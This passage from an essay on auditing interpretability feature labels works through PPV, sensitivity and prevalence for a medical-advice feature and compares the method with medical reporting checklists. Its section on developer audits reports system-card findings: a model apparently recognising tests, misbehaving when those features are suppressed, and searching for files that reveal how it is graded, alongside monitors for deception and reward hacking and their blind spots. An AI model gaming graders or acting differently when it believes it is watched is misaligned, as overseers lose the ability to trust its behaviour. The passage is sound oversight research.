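Each sampled message represents 20 messages in the first row, 50 in the second and 500 in the third. Without the human check, the judge's marks would have given a PPV of 0.36 and a sensitivity of 0.49. The six false marks in the third row would have counted as 3,000 missed requests.

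The 95% figure may not hold for inactive messages. Both the feature and the judge could miss a vague request, such as a passing mention of a sore knee, and the audit would then overestimate sensitivity. People could check by reading some of the inactive messages that the judge left unmarked.

### The decision changes

The weighted counts fill the four-cell table:

| | Request | Not a request |
|---|---|---|
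| Feature active | 4,000 (3,500 to 4,500) | 10,000 (9,500 to 10,500) |
| Feature inactive | 1,000 (600 to 1,600) | 985,000 |

The interval for missed requests covers only messages with a health word. People confirmed no requests in a sample of 1,900 messages without a health word, but the sample is so small that the 950,000 messages it came from could still contain about 1,600 requests.

The next table compares the audit with the first test. The middle column recalculates the first test's results at a prevalence of 0.5%.

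| | First test | First test at 0.5% | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| PPV | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.42 |

The developer would have approved the feature after the first test but should reject it after the audit. The 95% interval for PPV is 0.25 to 0.32, well below the required 0.5. Reviewers would spend about 167 hours a month on 10,000 false flags. Sensitivity probably meets the required 0.75, but its interval of 0.73 to 0.87 extends below that, and 1,600 more missed requests would lower the estimate to 0.61.

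Recalculating the first test at the right prevalence gives a PPV close to the audited one, but this is partly luck. The false positive rate came from one firing in 100 messages, so its 95% interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4%. The recalculated PPV could therefore be from 0.08 to 0.95, a range too wide to support either decision.

The feature could still be useful as a first filter. A slower, more accurate classifier would then process 14,000 messages a month instead of a million, though it would not catch requests the feature missed.

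### A better label

The rival labels explain the false flags. The scores below come from the same sample, after the same human checks.

| Label | Prevalence | Sensitivity | PPV | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for advice about medicines | 0.16% | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Request for medical advice | 0.50% | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Description of symptoms | 1.55% | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Health or medicine | 4.73% | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.41 |

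"Description of symptoms" fits much better than the original label. In this example, every request for medical advice also describes symptoms, but so do many messages that ask for no advice, such as short stories, biology coursework and notes about sick pets. The feature fires on 80% of the requests and 75% of these near-misses, so it barely distinguishes between them.

The first test was unlikely to reveal this. Near-misses of this kind make up about 1% of the traffic, so 100 random messages had a one in three chance of containing none. An auditor can also collect and test 100 near-misses, but should keep their score separate, because adding them to the main sample without weights would make them far too common.

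The auditor's second probe set is a million messages from a tutoring site, where biology coursework is common and only 0.1% of messages ask for medical advice. The feature fires on 20,000 messages. Of these, 800 (4%) ask for medical advice and 17,000 (85%) describe symptoms. "Description of symptoms" therefore fits the feature well on both sets, while the original label fits even worse on the second set than on the first.

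Auditors can also look for such differences within a single probe set by scoring each language or type of customer separately. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite an exercise test for heart disease whose ratio Se/(1 − Sp) was 17.0 in patients with systolic blood pressure of 100 to 140, but 3.8 in those with higher pressure.

If the auditor had not thought of "description of symptoms", the best F1 would have been 0.42. With a minimum of 0.5, the result would have been "no label". That result would apply only to the candidates tested, since someone may later think of a better one.

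DECODE, a system by Kim and colleagues, helps researchers sort features into five categories, four of which describe ways labelling can fail. Features are labelled "noisy activation" if their active examples have no coherent pattern, so no label would fit. They are labelled "missed syntax" or "missed context" if they have a pattern that the explanations left out. Pairs of features that divide a concept arbitrarily are "incoherent splitting", and the rest are "well-explained". The categories suggest different remedies, such as rewriting the explanation or retraining the autoencoder. However, researchers see only 20 activating examples per feature and rely on automated scores to check whether an explanation also fits inactive text, so they could easily accept a label that is too broad.

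A feature that never fires on the probe data should count as untested rather than as having no label. Van der Ben and colleagues required ten activating examples per feature, which excluded 51% of the Apertus-8B features.

### Three uses that need different evidence

A researcher browsing features for something to study needs only a rough label, so it is enough to check that the label fits a range of active examples. The label "request for medical advice", for example, would have led a researcher to roughly the right feature. If a label is wrong, the researcher will probably notice after reading a few examples and will have lost only a few minutes.

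To claim that a model represents a concept, researchers need evidence that the feature distinguishes the concept from its near-misses, that rival labels fit less well, and that the result holds on more than one dataset. The concept's prevalence in the assistant's traffic matters less for this claim, so Youden's index or ROC AUC is suitable. The feature's firing rates on requests for advice and on other descriptions of symptoms differ by only 0.05, which is strong evidence against the claim that it represents such requests. Even a large difference would show only that the feature carries the information. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the feature's activation and observe what happens.

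A feature's usefulness as a detector depends on its sensitivity and PPV in the target population, at the threshold the detector will use. It matters less whether the label describes everything the feature responds to. A feature that responds to descriptions of symptoms could be a good detector of medical requests on a telephone advice line, where nearly everyone who describes symptoms wants advice.

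### Labelled features in developers' audits

Anthropic's reports on its own models include all three uses. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) compares the finished model with an earlier version from the same training run and lists, for each of six datasets, the ten features whose activation increased most. On several datasets designed to elicit misbehaviour, features for fake or fictional content were near the top, which suggested that the model had become more likely to recognise the scenarios in them as tests.

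An automated pipeline wrote most of the labels in the list, and an asterisk marks those that people replaced. The list includes no accuracy figures for either kind of label. The four features Anthropic studied most closely, including "fake or suspicious content", all had labels written by people, so the main finding depends less on the automated pipeline than the full list might suggest.

Anthropic also tested whether such features affected behaviour by suppressing these four and other related directions, one at a time, in 100 invented scenarios where the model normally never misbehaved. Suppressing some of them made the model misbehave in up to 8% or 9% of cases, while suppressing ten random features produced no misbehaviour. This is good evidence that the chosen directions influence behaviour, but weaker evidence for their labels, because a feature for suspicious content in general could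 have the same effect as one for recognising tests.

The four features were poor detectors. Across 1,000 responses, they had modest success separating those that mentioned being in a test from those that did not. Among the responses that did not mention it, they predicted misbehaviour only weakly.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a larger monitoring system, which used pairs of contrasting texts to find features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). The system sampled the model's transcripts during training and flagged those in which a feature's highest activation was above the 99th percentile of a comparison set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed those where the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing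 fiction. People reviewed the most worrying groups. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model was searching for files that would reveal how its work was graded.

If the training transcripts resembled the comparison set, each feature would flag about 1% of them regardless of how common the behaviour was. For behaviour that occurs in one transcript in 1,000, at most a tenth of a feature's flags could be correct. Later filtering and human review could remove most of the false flags but could not recover cases that no feature had flagged. Anthropic's description of the system includes neither the share of flags that were correct (the PPV) nor an estimate of missed cases. These figures matter little for finding examples of bad behaviour, which is the purpose Anthropic presents, but they would matter a great deal for a claim that some behaviour was rare. The system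 already separates out uninteresting firings, so counting them for each feature would be an easy first step towards estimating PPV.

The same system card gives a reason not to infer a feature's effects from its label. Strongly amplifying a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made the model less likely to hunt for passwords and other credentials, and it often refused the task instead. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the action and the idea that it is bad.

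The card also describes a test for false alarms that would be useful in a label audit. Anthropic trained a model to describe Claude's activations in words, then checked the descriptions for signs that Claude thought it was being tested. Such signs appeared in 7.6% of Claude's turns in simulated audits, usually when Claude hadn't mentioned a test. As a control, Anthropic checked about 2,700 turns from ordinary coding sessions inside the company and found them in about 0.3%. False alarms were therefore rare in those sessions, but Anthropic notes that they could be more common in high-stakes conversations, which would resemble the tests more closely.

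### What medical checklists add

Medicine has separate tools for reporting studies of test accuracy and for judging them. STARD lists what a study should report. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) has 30 items. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends the list to 40 items for tests that use AI, of which 18 are new or modified.

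QUADAS helps reviewers judge whether a study's results are biased and whether they apply to the patients in question. QUADAS-2 covers patient selection, the test, the reference standard, and flow and timing. Its replacement, *QUADAS-3*, which Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues published in February 2026, covers participants, the test, the target condition and analysis.

Most of the items have a close equivalent for unit labels. The numbers in the table refer to STARD-AI items, and the grouping by QUADAS-3 domain is approximate.

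| QUADAS-3 domain | STARD-AI item | Equivalent for a label |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | How the study found and selected participants (7, 8, 10) | Source of the inputs and each one's chance of selection |
| Participants | Severity of disease and alternative diagnoses (26a, 26b) | Faint examples and near-misses |
| Participants | Whether the data match the intended population (28) | Prevalence in the probe data and the target population |
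| Test | Cut-off, and whether researchers set it in advance (15c) | Activation threshold |
| Target condition | Reference standard and the reason for choosing it (16a, 16b) | Concept source, with a written definition of the concept |
| Target condition | Whether assessors knew the test results (17b) | Whether the judge saw the activations |
| Analysis | Handling of indeterminate results (19) | Handling of inputs that partly express the concept |
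| Analysis | Cross tabulation and precision (30, 31) | All four cells, with intervals |

Some STARD-AI items don't apply to label audits. STARD-AI calls for reporting the time between the test and the reference standard, and any treatment patients had in between (27). A stored message doesn't change before a judge reads it, although retraining the model can change what a unit responds to. Adverse events from the test (32) have no equivalent either. Approval from an ethics committee (6) is usually unnecessary for public text, but private messages still need protection. *AUDIT-AI*, a protocol for a non-clinical audit, similarly marks the clinical items as not applicable.

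The medical tools also have no items about searching for a concept, because the disease is fixed from the start. An audit report should therefore add the rival labels, the number of candidates in the original search, and whether the final score comes from fresh data.

Two of the changes in QUADAS-3 are useful for auditing labels. Reviewers now judge each estimate separately instead of giving one verdict on the whole study. In the worked audit, the PPV estimate is fairly secure because it comes from a random sample of 700 active messages, while the sensitivity estimate is less so because it depends on the word search and on a sample with no confirmed requests. According to the University of Bristol, which hosts the tool, reviewers also begin by defining an ideal accuracy trial, which they can compare with the real study. For the medical feature, the ideal audit would have careful readers mark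 every message in the month's traffic without seeing any activations.

Researchers don't always follow reporting checklists. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of ultrasound in acute care and found that they reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. According to *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts*, reporting did become more complete after STARD was introduced. In one study's completed copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, the entries for sample size and error analysis are blank.

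### The stability check

Interpretability researchers have also begun to develop reporting standards. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a checklist with five fields:

- the text corpus
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers chose them
- the number of random draws
- the explainer model
- at least one measure of stability.

They also propose a Stability Check, which repeats the scoring several times and changes one part of the pipeline each time. They recommend varying the random draw of examples because this takes the fewest resources to repeat. A metric passes if its intraclass correlation is at least 0.5 and the lists of top-scoring features overlap at least twice as much as they would by chance. None of the four metrics in their experiments reached 0.5 across draws.

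This check tests whether a second run would select the same features, which the medical checklists do not cover. But van der Ben and colleagues point out that passing it does not make a score valid. Repeating the first test of the medical feature would probably give an F1 near 0.97 every time, because each new draw would compare obvious requests with random messages.

Their checklist has no field for the concept's prevalence, the inactive examples, the scorer model or the target population. Researchers could fill in all five fields and still report only a balanced test. If the checklist included those four items, as well as a definition of the concept and the four-cell table, it would cover most of the distortions that affect labels and still fit on one page.

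### What an audit costs

The worked audit of a single feature requires a language model to judge 3,320 messages and people to read about 1,500. At that rate, people would have to read messages nearly 25 million times to audit an autoencoder with 16,384 features.

Auditors can save work by starting with the steps that need the fewest readings. Comparing prevalence with the firing rate took 1,000 readings and already suggested that the medical feature would fail. Auditors can also use one random sample of inputs as the inactive sample for many features, since each feature is inactive on nearly all of it. The judge would still have to mark the sample separately for each label.

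The results are also less precise than those of a balanced test of similar size. In the worked audit, most of the uncertainty about sensitivity comes from messages without a health word. Reducing the possible number of missed requests among those messages from 1,600 to 160 would require a sample of 19,000 messages instead of 1,900.

If the target population is unknown, for example because the product has no users yet or privacy rules prevent anyone from reading users' messages, the auditor can calculate PPV for a range of prevalences. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the medical feature's PPV would be 0.04 at a prevalence of 0.05%, 0.29 at 0.5% and 0.81 at 5%. It would reach the required 0.5 only if at least 1.2% of messages were requests.

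This range does not account for a different mix of near-misses, which could change PPV just as much. A developer who expects prevalence well above 1.2% could try the feature on a small share of early traffic, and should repeat the audit there before relying on it.
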